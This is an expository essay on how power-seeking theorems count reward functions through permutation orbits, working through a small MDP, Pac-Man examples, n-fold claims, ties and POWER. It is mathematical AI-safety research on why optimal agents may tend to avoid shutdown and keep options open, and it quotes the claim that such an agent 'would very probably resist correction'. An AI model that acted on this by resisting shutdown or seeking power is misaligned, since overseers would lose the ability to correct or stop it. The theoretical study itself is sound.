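# Counting Reward Functions by Permutation: What "Most Goals" Means in Power-Seeking Theorems

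## Reward functions, and the difficulty of saying "most"

Power-seeking theorems are mathematical results about when an artificial agent does best by avoiding shutdown, gathering resources or otherwise keeping its options open. They grew out of the instrumental convergence thesis, an informal claim in the AI safety literature that the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out in 2014. The thesis is that some intermediate aims, such as survival or acquiring resources, help with a wide range of final goals, so a wide range of intelligent agents will probably pursue those aims.

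Turner, Smith and colleagues, in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, formalized the thesis as the claim that, in many environments, seeking power is optimal for most reward functions. They circulated a first draft in 2019, and the version with the counting method described here dates from 2021. The theorems model a goal as a reward function, which assigns a number to each state of an environment. Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, lists this work alongside theorems by Benson-Tilsen and Soares and by Krakovna and Kramar, which are also attempts to make the idea precise. Since there are infinitely many reward functions, the meaning of the claim depends on how "most" is defined.

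### A small environment

The 2021 theorems concern Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical model of an agent that acts step by step. A state is one complete configuration of the environment. In each state the agent takes an action, and the probability of each possible next state depends only on the current state and the action.

Turner and colleagues work with an environment of eight states. They label the states with arrows; plain letters are easier to follow. The agent begins at Start and has three moves:

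- *Left* leads to L, and from there to L1 or L2. The agent can stay in L1 for ever or go back and forth between L1 and L2, but it cannot stay in L2.
- *Right* leads to R, and from there to R1 or R2. The agent can stay in either, or go back and forth.
- The remaining move leads to End, a terminal state: whatever the agent does there, it remains there. Models of this kind often represent shutdown by a terminal state.

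The two sides match except in one respect, which is that the agent can settle in R2 and cannot settle in L2.

A policy is a rule that names an action for every state. As the agent follows its policy it collects the reward of each state it visits, and a discount rate γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. A reward that comes t steps ahead has weight γ^t, so the value of a path through states s0, s1, s2 and so on is

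R(s0) + γR(s1) + γ²R(s2) + …

An optimal policy is one that makes this sum as large as possible. Every reward function has at least one optimal policy, and some have several.

Suppose the reward is 1 at L, 0.4 at R1 and 0 everywhere else. Going left earns 1 once, after one step, which is worth γ. Going right and staying in R1 earns 0.4 at every step from the second onwards, which is worth 0.4γ²/(1−γ). Left is optimal at γ = 0.5, where the two values are 0.5 and 0.2, and right is optimal at γ = 0.9, where they are 0.9 and 3.24. At γ = 0 only the next state matters, and as γ approaches 1 the choice depends on long-run average reward.

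Engineers usually start with a reward function and look for a good policy. Turner and colleagues instead fix the environment and ask how the optimal policy changes as the reward function varies. In one of their examples, they keep Pac-Man's maze and ghosts but let any assignment of numbers to game configurations replace the score. That includes assignments nobody would think of as a goal, such as a reward for one exact arrangement of leftover pellets.

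### Why there is no simple count

A reward function for the eight-state environment is a list of eight real numbers. The set of lists that make left optimal and the set that make right optimal are both uncountable and have the same cardinality. Comparing how many lists are in each set therefore cannot show that most reward functions favor left or right, and the same is true in almost any environment of interest.

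Volume does not help much either. Multiplying every reward by ten does not change the optimal policy, so each collection extends to infinity and has infinite volume. To compare their sizes usefully, one has to bound the space or weight some regions more than others, which in practice means choosing a probability distribution over reward functions.

The obvious way to make "most" precise is to draw each state's reward independently from the same distribution (independent and identically distributed, or IID, rewards), say uniformly between 0 and 1. In the eight-state environment, as the discount rate γ approaches 1, the probability of being optimal is then about 47% for right, 29% for left and 24% for End. Right is optimal much more often than left, but for less than half of the reward functions drawn. In this literature "most" compares two options with each other, though it is easily misread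 as a claim about an outright majority. Right's advantage also depends on the discount rate. At γ = 0, left and right are equally likely to be optimal, because the agent goes to whichever neighbouring state has the largest reward.

Other distributions give other answers, as Turner and colleagues show with two extreme cases at γ = 0.5. The first distribution puts all its probability on the reward function that gives reward 1 at L and 0 elsewhere, so left is optimal with probability 1 and right with probability 0. The second puts all its probability on the reward function that gives reward 1 at R and 0 elsewhere, which reverses these probabilities. Mathematicians call such single-case distributions "degenerate", though anyone who knows exactly which reward function an agent has holds a belief of this form. Mixing the two distributions in different proportions can give left any probability of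 being optimal between 0 and 1.

The uniform draw has some claim to being the neutral choice, because it is the maximum-entropy distribution on that range, meaning the one that builds in the least information. But designers choose reward functions for a purpose rather than drawing each state's reward at random. A sceptic can therefore accept every theorem about uniform draws and still deny that it bears on the reward functions people choose.

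### Permutations and orbits

A permutation here is a one-to-one relabelling of the states. It keeps the same reward values but changes which state gets which value. The orbit of a reward function is the set of all reward functions that permutations can produce from it.

An environment with two states, A and B, is enough to see how this works. At A the agent can stay or go to B; at B it must go back to A. If the reward is 1 at A and 0 at B, the agent does best to stay at A. There are only two permutations of two states: leave them as they are, or swap them. Swapping puts 0 at A and 1 at B, and now the agent does best to go to B whenever it can, which means alternating. Writing the reward at A first, the orbit is

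{(1, 0), (0, 1)}.

The reward function (7, −2) likewise has the orbit {(7, −2), (−2, 7)}. The orbit of (3, 3) has only one member, and staying and alternating are tied under that reward function.

Each reward function for this environment is a point on a plane, with the reward at A on one axis and the reward at B on the other. An orbit consists of a point and its mirror image across the diagonal. Staying is optimal on one side of the diagonal and alternating is optimal on the other, so every orbit of two has one member on each side. Although there are uncountably many reward functions, grouping them into pairs lets us count how many in each pair make staying optimal.

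Larger environments work the same way, but with larger orbits. With eight states, a reward function that assigns 1 to a single state and 0 to the rest has an orbit of eight. If all eight rewards differ, the orbit has 8! = 40,320 members. The reward functions in an orbit all contain the same numbers and differ only in which states those numbers are assigned to.

Choosing between the two extreme distributions from the eight-state environment meant choosing between a reward function that gives a reward of 1 at L and one that gives 1 at R. Both belong to the same orbit, since swapping L and R turns one into the other, so counting within the orbit includes both. "Most" is then a claim about every orbit, roughly that at least as many of its members favour the second option as favour the first. Turner and colleagues also apply the relabelling to whole probability distributions, with a known reward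 function as a special case. The count gives every member of an orbit the same weight, so reading it as a forecast assumes that the members are equally likely.

### From fixed distributions to orbits

The early theorems, from the 2019 draft onwards, assumed that rewards were independent and identically distributed. Alexander Turner, the lead author and then a doctoral student at Oregon State University, searched on and off for about half a year for results that held for arbitrary distributions. The tool he needed was already in his proofs for independent rewards, which used a permutation that maps the smaller set of options into the larger one. Applying the same permutation to a reward function that favours the smaller set produces one that favours the larger.

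Turner presented the orbit version in June 2021. His main objection to the earlier results was that they described what to expect from an agent when nothing is known about its objective, whereas people who build systems know something about the objective. He compared the situation to Minesweeper. Knowing that at least half of the tiles hide mines says little about the risk to a player who has some reason to click only on the left. The new theorems were more like a guarantee that, of any tile and its mirror image, at least one hides a mine. This guarantee is stronger, but a player who clicks only on one side can still be safe every time if all the mines are on the other.

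Turner had further reasons for using orbits. Orbits divide the set of all reward functions into non-overlapping groups, so a claim about at least half of every orbit is stronger than a claim about half of all reward functions under a uniform measure. It rules out any especially benign family of goals in which a designer could attach the rewards to the wrong states and never create a reason to seek power. Orbits also drew attention to symmetries in the environment, which Turner had come to see as the main cause of instrumental convergence. Permutations also make proofs easier. For example, a program that computes a permuted reward function need only be a little longer than the program for the original, and Turner used this to argue that a preference for simple reward functions cannot remove power-seeking ones altogether.

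*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021), presented at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, has more than one wording of its central claim. In a preprint, the result holds for "most prior beliefs one might have about the agent's reward function". In the conference abstract, it holds for "most reward functions". The second wording seems safer, because a reader who sees "prior beliefs" may mistake a count of reward functions for a prediction.

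*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) generalises the 2021 work by dropping the requirement that the agent be optimal. Turner and Tadepalli permute whatever parameter a decision procedure takes as input, such as a reward function, and ask whether at least n times as many members of each orbit favour one option as favour another. The 2021 definition is the case n = 1. Turner's dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), presents the two papers as consecutive chapters of a single argument about when AI systems will tend to seek power.

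### Optimal for most goals, or likely to arise

The theorems of 2021 concern what most reward functions make optimal in a given environment. This is a mathematical question, and the environment, the discount rate and the definition of "most" settle it. It is easy to confuse with the empirical question of which goals a training process produces, which is about data, network architectures and learning algorithms. None of these appears in the theorems.

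In reinforcement learning, developers use a reward function to adjust a network during training, but the network need not end up pursuing that reward function. Turner and Tadepalli concede in a footnote that they use the term "somewhat loosely" when they let reward functions stand for a trained agent's goals. Reward changes the network through gradients, the small corrections that training makes to its parameters, and this does not ensure that the network will maximise reward in situations unlike those it trained on. Turner's dissertation opens with a scenario in which developers reward some agents for completing tasks, and the agents acquire objectives of their own that went along with task reward during training but have little to do with human interests. In such a case, the learned goal differs from the reward function used in training, and a count over reward functions does not by itself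 show how often either will occur.

Turner and colleagues caution that learned policies are rarely optimal, and that their results do not prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power. They also grant that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, which is prior information to take into account. Turner goes further in the abstract of his dissertation, where he takes his theorems to suggest that, since most agent goals conflict with human ones, an agent "would very probably resist correction". To get from "most" to "very probably", he must assume that training does not strongly favour the reward functions in an orbit under which accepting correction is optimal.

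## How the count within an orbit works

Turner and Tadepalli explain the count with a simplified version of Pac-Man that has three possible endings. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he survives and gets either a cherry or an apple. A is the set {death}, and B is the set {cherry, apple}. A utility function assigns a number to each ending, much as a reward function does to each state, and the agent picks the ending with the largest number.

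Suppose the numbers are 10 for death, 5 for the cherry and 0 for the apple. There are six ways to assign these three numbers to the three endings:

| Death | Cherry | Apple | Best ending | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | death | A |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | death | A |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | cherry | B |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | cherry | B |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | apple | B |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | apple | B |

Death is optimal under two of the six arrangements and survival under four. Each ending receives the largest number in exactly two arrangements, and survival covers two endings while death covers one. The counts are the same for any three numbers, as long as no two are equal.

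### How large an orbit is

With d outcomes and d different numbers, an orbit has d! members. Repeated numbers make it smaller, since swapping two equal numbers changes nothing. If one number appears m1 times, another m2 times and so on, the size is

d! / (m1! × m2! × …).

The earlier reward function for the eight-state environment assigns 1 to L, 0.4 to R1 and 0 to the other six states, so its orbit has 8!/6! = 56 members.

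Orbits of different sizes can split differently. For an agent that picks the best ending in Pac-Man, the possibilities include these:

| Numbers | Members | Survival strictly better | Tie | Death strictly better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 5, 0 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| 10, 0, 0 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 10, 10, 0 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 5, 5, 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

When numbers repeat, several permutations produce the same utility function, but the orbit includes that function only once. This doesn't change the proportions, because the same number of permutations produces each member of an orbit. For example, with utilities of 10, 0 and 0, each of the three members comes from two of the six permutations. Survival leads by 4 to 2 when counting permutations and by 2 to 1 when counting members.

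### The definition in symbols

To compare A with B, we need a score for each. In the Pac-Man example, f(B | u) is 1 if some ending in B has the highest utility under u, and 0 otherwise. f(A | u) is defined the same way. The score could also be the probability that an agent picks an ending in B, for example.

Turner and colleagues stated the 2021 definition for probability distributions over reward functions. Let f1 and f2 be two scores that depend on the distribution D, and write #{…} for the number of members that meet a condition. Then f1 ≥_most f2 means that, for every D in the class under study,

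#{D′ in the orbit of D : f1(D′) > f2(D′)} ≥ #{D′ in the orbit of D : f1(D′) < f2(D′)}.

The count works like a vote among the members of the orbit. Each member counts as a vote for whichever of f1 and f2 scores strictly higher on it, and ties count as abstentions. The claim f1 ≥_most f2 means that f1 gets at least as many votes as f2 in every orbit.

Turner and Tadepalli's version of 2022 adds the factor n, which is at least 1. They write θ for the parameter they permute, and Θ for the set of parameters under consideration. The n-fold claim, f(B | θ) ≥ⁿ_most f(A | θ), means that for every θ in Θ,

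#{θ′ in the orbit of θ : f(B | θ′) > f(A | θ′)} ≥ n × #{θ′ in the orbit of θ : f(B | θ′) < f(A | θ′)}.

This means that in each orbit, ignoring ties, at least n times as many members favour B as favour A. All four Pac-Man orbits above satisfy this for n = 2. No larger n works for the game as a whole, because in the orbit of (10, 5, 0) exactly twice as many members favour B as favour A.

Both definitions require the inequality to hold in every orbit, so a single orbit where it fails refutes the claim. The 2022 definition counts only the orbit members inside Θ, so leaving permutations of θ out of Θ can change the result. For example, if Θ contained only the two Pac-Man utility functions that give 10 to death, the count would be two to zero in favor of death, and the claim about survival would be false.

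If an orbit has only one member, f1 must be at least as large as f2 for that member. If f2 were strictly greater, the count would be one to zero in favor of f2, which the definition rules out. A distribution that draws each state's reward independently from the same source has such an orbit, because permuting the states does not change the distribution. The older results for independent rewards therefore follow from the orbit version. In the eight-state environment, right is at least as likely to be optimal as left under any such distribution, which agrees with the figures given earlier for uniform rewards.

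### Why one permutation is enough

Listing every member of an orbit is practical with three endings but impractical in most environments. The proofs instead find a single permutation φ such that whenever a utility function u strictly favours A, the permuted function φ·u strictly favours B. Swapping death with the cherry is such a permutation, because if death has the strictly largest utility before the swap, the cherry has it afterwards.

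For any orbit, let S_A be the set of members that strictly favour A and S_B the set of members that strictly favour B. The argument has three steps.

1. φ maps every member of S_A to a member of S_B. The result is still in the same orbit, because an orbit contains all permutations of its members.
2. φ never maps two different members to the same one. Every permutation has an inverse, so if φ·u = φ·v, applying the inverse to both sides gives u = v. Mathematicians call a map of this kind an injection.
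3. S_B therefore has at least as many members as S_A.

Swapping death with the cherry sorts the six Pac-Man utility functions into three pairs. Writing the utilities in the order death, cherry, apple, the pairs are:

- (10, 5, 0) and (5, 10, 0), where death is best in one and the cherry in the other;
- (10, 0, 5) and (0, 10, 5), which split in the same way;
- (5, 0, 10) and (0, 5, 10), where the apple is best in both.

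The swap turns any vote for death into a vote for survival, so a pair can contain at most one vote for death. Some pairs, like the last one, contain two votes for survival, which gives survival its lead.

The eight-state environment has the same pattern. The permutation there swaps L with R, L1 with R1 and L2 with R2. At γ = 0.5, as shown earlier, left is optimal for the reward function with 1 at L and 0.4 at R1. The permuted function has 1 at R and 0.4 at L1, and right is optimal by the same margin. A second reward function has 1 at R2, 0.9 at L2 and 0 elsewhere. Right has value 0.5, because the agent can settle in R2. Left has value 0.3, because the agent has to leave L2 at every other step. After the swap the larger reward is at L2, but right still has the higher value, 0.45 compared with about 0.33, so right is optimal for both reward functions in this pair.

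Some decision rules have no suitable permutation. Turner and Tadepalli give the example of an agent that chooses death whatever its parameter is. Relabelling the utilities doesn't change that choice, so every member of every orbit favours death. The number of endings in which the agent survives therefore doesn't determine what most of an orbit favours unless the agent's choice responds to the permutation.

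### Where the factor n comes from

Pac-Man has a second useful swap, between death and the apple. The two utility functions that favour death are (10, 5, 0) and (10, 0, 5), and the swaps change them as follows:

| Favours death | After swapping death and cherry | After swapping death and apple |
|---|---|---|
| (10, 5, 0) | (5, 10, 0) | (0, 5, 10) |
| (10, 0, 5) | (0, 10, 5) | (5, 0, 10) |

The four results are all different and all favour survival, so at least twice as many members of the orbit must favour survival as favour death.

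In general, suppose that there are n permutations φ1, …, φn, each of which maps every member of S_A into S_B. Each image φi·S_A has as many members as S_A, because φi is an injection. If no two of these images overlap, their sizes add up:

|S_B| ≥ |φ1·S_A| + … + |φn·S_A| = n|S_A|.

Here |S| stands for the number of members of S. This is the n-fold inequality.

The images must not overlap. Turner and Tadepalli show what goes wrong when they do, using the numbers 1, 2 and 3 and an artificial rule for scoring the endings. The rule scores death above survival for (1, 3, 2), (2, 1, 3) and (3, 2, 1), and survival above death for (1, 2, 3), (2, 3, 1) and (3, 1, 2). Each arrangement that favours death is a single swap away from (1, 2, 3), and swapping any two of its numbers gives an arrangement that favours survival.

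Both swaps from the previous example therefore meet the simple proof's requirement, but they map the three arrangements that favour death onto the same three that favour survival. The count is three against three, so the claim holds for n = 1 and fails for n = 2, even though two permutations are available.

Turner and colleagues left open in 2021 whether an environment with a million suitable permutations would have stronger incentives than an environment with one. The 2022 theorem gives the environment with a million a larger factor if the permutations' images are separate. Permutations that all lead to the same members of the orbit would add nothing beyond the first.

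### From n to a share of the orbit

An n-fold claim also puts a lower limit on the share of each orbit for which B is at least as good as A. In one orbit, let b be the number of members that strictly favour B, a the number that strictly favour A, and t the number of ties. By assumption b ≥ na, so

a ≤ b/n ≤ (b + t)/n.

Adding b + t to both sides gives a bound on the size of the whole orbit:

a + b + t ≤ (b + t)(1 + 1/n) = (b + t)(n + 1)/n.

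Dividing through, we get

(b + t)/(a + b + t) ≥ n/(n + 1).

For n = 1 the limit is one half, which Turner and colleagues proved in 2021. For n = 2 it is two-thirds, and the orbit of (10, 5, 0) meets it exactly. Turner and Tadepalli mention a case where going right opens up 500 times as many options as going left. If the 500-fold claim holds in that case, right is at least as good as left for 500/501 of every orbit, or about 99.8%.

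The limit applies to members for which B is at least as good as A, including ties. It gives no minimum for the share that strictly favours B.

### Ties

Ties can make up most of an orbit. Turner and Tadepalli give the example of a satisficer, an agent that chooses at random among all endings whose utility reaches a threshold. They set the threshold at 3 and again use the utilities 10, 5 and 0, so two endings always qualify. If death has utility 0, both fruits qualify and the agent is certain to survive. Otherwise, death and one fruit qualify, and the agent chooses each with probability one half. Survival is therefore more likely than death under two of the six utility functions, and the other four are ties.

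In their caption, Turner and Tadepalli say the share that strictly favours survival is two-thirds for all four decision rules in their table. This is correct for three of the rules, but the share for the satisficer is one-third. The mistake does not affect their theorem, because a count of two to zero satisfies the definition.

That count satisfies the definition for every n, since 2 ≥ n × 0 however large n is. It would be wrong to conclude that the satisficer has an enormous tendency to survive. With the threshold still at 3, other sets of numbers give other counts:

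| Numbers | Survival strictly more likely | Tie | Death strictly more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 5, 4 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 10, 5, 0 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 10, 1, 0 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| 2, 1, 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 |

When the three endings are assigned 10, 5 and 4, all of them qualify, so survival has probability two-thirds under every permutation. With 2, 1 and 0, no ending qualifies, and both scores are 0 by convention. The orbit of (10, 1, 0) limits the general claim to n = 2. The factor n therefore describes the least favourable orbit, and other orbits may differ considerably.

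An orbit made up entirely of ties satisfies the claim in both directions. Comparing an option with itself always produces such orbits, so the option is formally "better than itself" for most utility functions, for any n. B ≥_most A can therefore hold even when there is no difference between A and B.

Several of the 2021 theorems have a second part, which gives conditions under which the reverse claim, A ≥_most B, is false. The reverse claim is false if even one orbit has strictly more members that favour B than favour A. Together, the two parts establish a real asymmetry, because at least as many members favour B as favour A in every orbit, and strictly more do in at least one.

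### Narrow and wide margins

The count also leaves out how strongly each member favours its option. Turner and Tadepalli consider several decision rules, including Boltzmann rationality, where the agent chooses each ending with probability proportional to e^(u/T). The temperature T controls how random the choice is. At T = 1, with the numbers 10, 5 and 0, the agent picks the best ending with a probability of about 99.3%. That ending is death under two of the utility functions and survival under the other four, so survival leads by 4 to 2.

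At T = 10, death is only slightly more likely than survival under the same two utility functions, at about 50.6%, and the count is still 4 to 2. Raising the temperature to 11 lowers the chance of death to about 49.1%, which hardly changes the agent's behaviour but changes the count to 6 to 0. The count is 6 to 0 here even though the agent chooses nearly at random, and it can be 4 to 2 when the agent's choice is close to certain under every utility function in the orbit.

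### Rankings of more than two options

The definition compares two options at a time, and the results do not necessarily combine into a ranking of three. Turner and colleagues point this out for three states of the eight-state environment, using POWER, their measure of how much an agent can achieve from a given state. For most distributions over reward functions, L1 has at least as much POWER as End, and for most, R1 has at least as much as L1. But the order End, L1, R1, from least to most POWER, need not hold for most distributions, because each comparison can hold for a different majority of the orbit.

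The n/(n + 1) limit shows how large the overlap has to be. If two comparisons both hold n-fold, each can fail for at most 1/(n + 1) of an orbit. Even if they never fail together, both hold for at least

1 − 2/(n + 1) = (n − 1)/(n + 1)

of it. For n = 1 this is zero, so two ordinary "most" claims guarantee nothing about the joint ranking. For n = 2 it is one-third, and for n = 500 it is about 99.6%. Large factors make joint rankings much safer, although the guarantee weakens with each comparison added to the chain.

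The comparisons can even go round in a circle. Take an orbit with three members and three scores, f1, f2 and f3:

| | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| f1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| f2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| f3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

f1 is greater than f2 for members 1 and 3. f2 is greater than f3 for members 1 and 2. And f3 is greater than f1 for members 2 and 3. Within this orbit each score beats the next by two to one, and the last beats the first. Voting theorists call the same pattern Condorcet's paradox: a majority can prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, although no individual voter has circular preferences.

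Scores like these can come from an ordinary decision problem. Suppose the agent chooses among three lotteries over death, the cherry and the apple. The first gives them probabilities of 3/6, 1/6 and 2/6, the second 2/6, 3/6 and 1/6, and the third 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. Take the three utility functions that each give 1 to one ending and 0 to the other two. The expected utilities are the numbers in the table divided by six, so most functions in this orbit rank the first lottery above the second, most rank the second above the third, and most rank the third above the first.

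All three preferences reverse in the orbit of utility functions that give 1 to two endings and 0 to the third. So no "most" claim about these lotteries holds across all utility functions, and the circle of preferences exists only if the analysis is limited to the first orbit.

Circles are also impossible once n is large enough. Without ties, each member of an orbit must disagree with at least one comparison in a circle of three. Each comparison can fail for at most 1/(n + 1) of the orbit, so 3/(n + 1) must be at least 1, and n cannot exceed 2. The example above is therefore as strong as a circle of three can be. A strict circle also cannot arise when the proof of each comparison shows that one finite set of options contains a relabelled copy of another and at least one other option, because each set in the circle would have to be larger than the next, and the last larger than the first.

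A "most" claim does combine safely with a claim that holds for every member. Turner and Tadepalli prove that if f1 ≥_most f2, f0 is never less than f1, and f3 is never greater than f2, then f0 ≥_most f3 with the same factor n. This holds because f0 exceeds f3 whenever f1 exceeds f2, and f3 can exceed f0 only when f2 exceeds f1. In Pac-Man, swapping the cherry and death shows that the cherry beats or draws with death in every orbit. Since "cherry or apple" is optimal whenever the cherry is, we can prove that survival also beats or draws with death without considering the apple. This shortcut gives only n = 1, and proving the factor of two requires considering the apple too.

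## From symmetries of an environment to claims about power

Finding a suitable permutation is easy in Pac-Man, because each ending has its own utility and swapping two utilities swaps the agent's choice. In a Markov decision process, however, the agent chooses between whole paths, and a path can collect rewards from several states. Turner and colleagues therefore look for permutations that turn the paths available after one choice into paths available after another. The eight-state environment, with its left region, right region and terminal state, allows only some permutations of this kind.

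### Paths as lists of visits

Turner and colleagues define a policy's visit distribution from a given starting state as a list with one number per state. Each number is the sum of the agent's visits to that state, with a visit t steps ahead given weight γ^t. In a random environment, it is the expected sum. The policy's value is the sum of these numbers, each multiplied by the reward at its state. The numbers always sum to 1/(1−γ), so policies differ only in how they divide this total among the states.

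From End, L1 and R1 the agent has these options:

| From | Option | Discounted visits | At γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| End | stay | End: 1/(1−γ) | End: 2 |
| L1 | stay | L1: 1/(1−γ) | L1: 2 |
| L1 | alternate with L2 | L1: 1/(1−γ²), L2: γ/(1−γ²) | L1: 4/3, L2: 2/3 |
| R1 | stay | R1: 1/(1−γ) | R1: 2 |
| R1 | alternate with R2 | R1: 1/(1−γ²), R2: γ/(1−γ²) | R1: 4/3, R2: 2/3 |
| R1 | move to R2 and stay | R1: 1, R2: γ/(1−γ) | R1: 1, R2: 1 |

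Starting from R1, alternating between R1 and R2 is never better than both of the other options, which are staying in R1 and moving to R2 for good. At γ = 0.5, its visits are a weighted average of theirs, with weight 1/3 on staying and 2/3 on moving. Its value is the same weighted average of their values, so it cannot exceed the larger one.

An option is non-dominated if it is strictly better than every other option for at least one reward function and discount rate. Alternating is dominated from R1 but non-dominated from L1. The agent cannot settle in L2, so when L2 has the higher reward, alternating is the best it can do.

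### POWER

Turner and colleagues understand power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. For a single reward function, the optimal value of a state measures how well an agent starting there could do. They average this over a distribution of reward functions and then make two corrections. They subtract the reward at the starting state, which the agent cannot affect, and they rescale the result so that it stays finite as γ approaches 1. This gives

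POWER_D(s, γ) = ((1−γ)/γ) × E[V*_R(s, γ) − R(s)].

Here V*_R(s, γ) is the value of an optimal policy from s, and E is the average over reward functions R drawn from D. The rewards must be bounded so that the average exists.

For rewards drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the values are:

| State | POWER | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| End | 1/2 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| L1 | (2/3 + γ/2)/(1+γ) | 0.611 | 0.588 |
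| R1 | 2/3 | 0.667 | 0.667 |

At End the agent gets End's reward, a single uniform draw that averages 1/2. From R1 it can settle in the better of two states, and the higher of two draws averages 2/3. L1 falls between these values because, when L2 has the higher reward, the agent can be in L2 only every other step.

POWER cannot exceed the highest reward in the environment, averaged over reward functions. It equals this bound if the agent can go from s to any state in one step and can stay in every state. With eight uniform rewards, the bound is 8/9. Turner and colleagues also prove that if two states can reach each other in one step with certainty, their POWER differs by at most (1−γ) times the range of possible rewards. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the difference is at most 0.01. A step that the agent can immediately reverse therefore changes POWER little when γ is close to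 1.

"Power-seeking" is a comparison between actions. One action seeks more POWER than another if the states it leads to have at least as much POWER on average. Entering a room seeks more POWER than shutting down, but it may not seek more POWER than entering a larger room.

Empowerment is an older, information-theoretic measure of how much an agent's actions affect what it observes n steps later. Turner and colleagues object that n is arbitrary and that two states can have equal empowerment even when one gives more control over the path as a whole. POWER replaces the fixed horizon with a discount rate but also requires a distribution D over goals. If D puts all its probability on the reward function with 1 at End and 0 elsewhere, End has the maximum possible POWER. Turner and colleagues therefore apply the orbit count to POWER as well as to optimal action.

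### States with more options

A set of options contains a copy of another set if a permutation that only swaps pairs of states turns the second set into part of the first. In the table, swapping L1 with R1 and L2 with R2 turns the left options into part of the right options. Staying in L1 becomes staying in R1, and alternating on the left becomes alternating on the right. Moving to R2 and staying there has no counterpart on the left.

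Proposition 6.6 of the 2021 paper applies when the options from a state s contain a copy of the non-dominated options from a state s′. In that case, at every discount rate,

POWER(s, γ) ≥_most POWER(s′, γ).

If s also has a non-dominated option outside the copy of the non-dominated options from s′, the reverse claim is false for γ strictly between 0 and 1. R1 meets both conditions when compared with L1. Swapping End with L1 or with R1 shows that each of these states also has at least as much POWER as End for most distributions.

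The proof is the injection argument, with distributions over reward functions as the members of the orbit. Suppose L1 has more POWER than R1 under D, and let φ·D be the permuted distribution. Then

POWER_φ·D(R1) ≥ POWER_D(L1) > POWER_D(R1) ≥ POWER_φ·D(L1).

The first inequality holds because, after the swap, the agent can do at least as well from R1 as it could from L1 before. The last holds because the same swap maps the options from L1 into those from R1. The permutation has to work in both directions, so the definition of a copy allows only swaps of pairs. For example, a reward of 1 at L1 and L2 and 0 elsewhere gives L1 an optimal value of 1/(1−γ) and R1 a value of 0, and the swap exchanges these values.

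The rest of the environment need not be symmetric, but the match between the two sets of options must be exact. Suppose the move from L1 to L2 fails one time in a hundred, leaving the agent in L1, while the moves on the right never fail. If the agent alternates on the left, its visits then match none of the options on the right, so the proposition no longer applies. R1 still has at least as much POWER for most distributions, because every relabelled option from L1 is an average of options from R1, but showing this takes a separate argument.

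### Keeping options open

Proposition 6.9 compares two actions at the same state. Going left from Start allows four visit distributions, depending on whether the agent visits L1 or L2 first and whether it then settles in L1 or alternates. Going right allows six. Swapping the left and right regions maps the four left distributions to four of the right ones. Of the remaining two, the one produced by going straight to R2 and staying there is non-dominated, and the one produced by visiting R1 once before settling in R2 is dominated.

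The proposition requires the options after one action to contain a copy of the options after the other. It then has two conclusions, each with a condition of its own:

- The action with more options seeks at least as much POWER for most distributions, provided the agent cannot return to the starting state after the action with fewer options.
- The action with more options is at least as likely to be optimal for most distributions, provided the agent has no other way into the states that the two actions lead to.

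Both claims hold at every discount rate. The extra non-dominated path to R2 makes the reverse claims false for γ strictly between 0 and 1, so right has an advantage over left.

To see why other routes to the states on the right matter, suppose the third move from Start led straight to R1 instead of End. Take the reward functions that give 1 to one state and 0 to the rest. Going left is optimal when the rewarded state is L, L1 or L2, and going right is optimal when it is R or R2. When it is R1, the third move is optimal because it gets there a step sooner. So left is optimal for three reward functions in this orbit and right for only two, even though going right still leads to more options than going left.

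The proposition doesn't cover the comparison between left and End either. An agent that takes the third move is in End from the first step onwards, whereas an agent that goes left has to pass through L before it can settle in L1. No relabelling turns one state into two, so the left-hand options do not contain a copy of the End option. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, nevertheless infers from the proposition that, at every discount rate, left is at least as likely to be optimal as shutdown for most distributions. A small orbit shows that this is false. Give one state a reward of 0 and the other seven a reward of 1:

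| State with reward 0 | Left optimal | End optimal |
|---|---|---|
| End | yes | no |
| L | no | yes |
| L1 | no | yes |
| any of the other five | yes | yes |

End beats left by two to one at every γ strictly between 0 and 1. Right also loses to End, by seven to six, in the orbit with two zeros and six ones. An agent that shuts down at once collects the same reward at every step, while an agent that enters a room may have to pass through a worse state first. To get a result about shutdown, Turner and colleagues consider agents for which the rewards collected along the way do not matter.

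### Where the agent ends up

At γ = 1 the agent maximises its average reward per step, so an option reduces to the share of time that the agent spends in each state in the long run. Turner and colleagues call these shares recurrent state distributions. They generalise the cycles of a deterministic environment to random ones. From Start there are six:

- all the time in L1, or half in L1 and half in L2;
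- all the time in R1, all in R2, or half in each;
- all the time in End.

Theorem 6.13 compares two sets of these long-run outcomes, D and D′. It applies if D contains a copy of D′ and no state in D or D′ also occurs in a non-dominated outcome outside both sets. Then, for most distributions over reward functions, D is at least as likely as D′ to contain an optimal outcome. The reverse claim is false if D has a non-dominated outcome outside the copy.

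The theorem covers right against left by the same swap as before. It also covers both rooms against End, because L and R no longer count. In the orbit with a single zero, left and End now tie at one each when the zero is at L.

The condition about shared states rules out some comparisons that look valid. Suppose D is "stay in L1" and D′ is "stay in End". Swapping the two states turns one option into the other, but alternating between L1 and L2 is in neither set and still uses L1. Suppose the rewards are 3 at End, 4 at L2, 1 at L1 and 0 elsewhere. Staying in End is optimal, since alternating averages only 2.5 per step. After the rewards at L1 and End are swapped, staying in L1 averages 3 per step and alternating averages 3.5, so neither D nor D′ is optimal.

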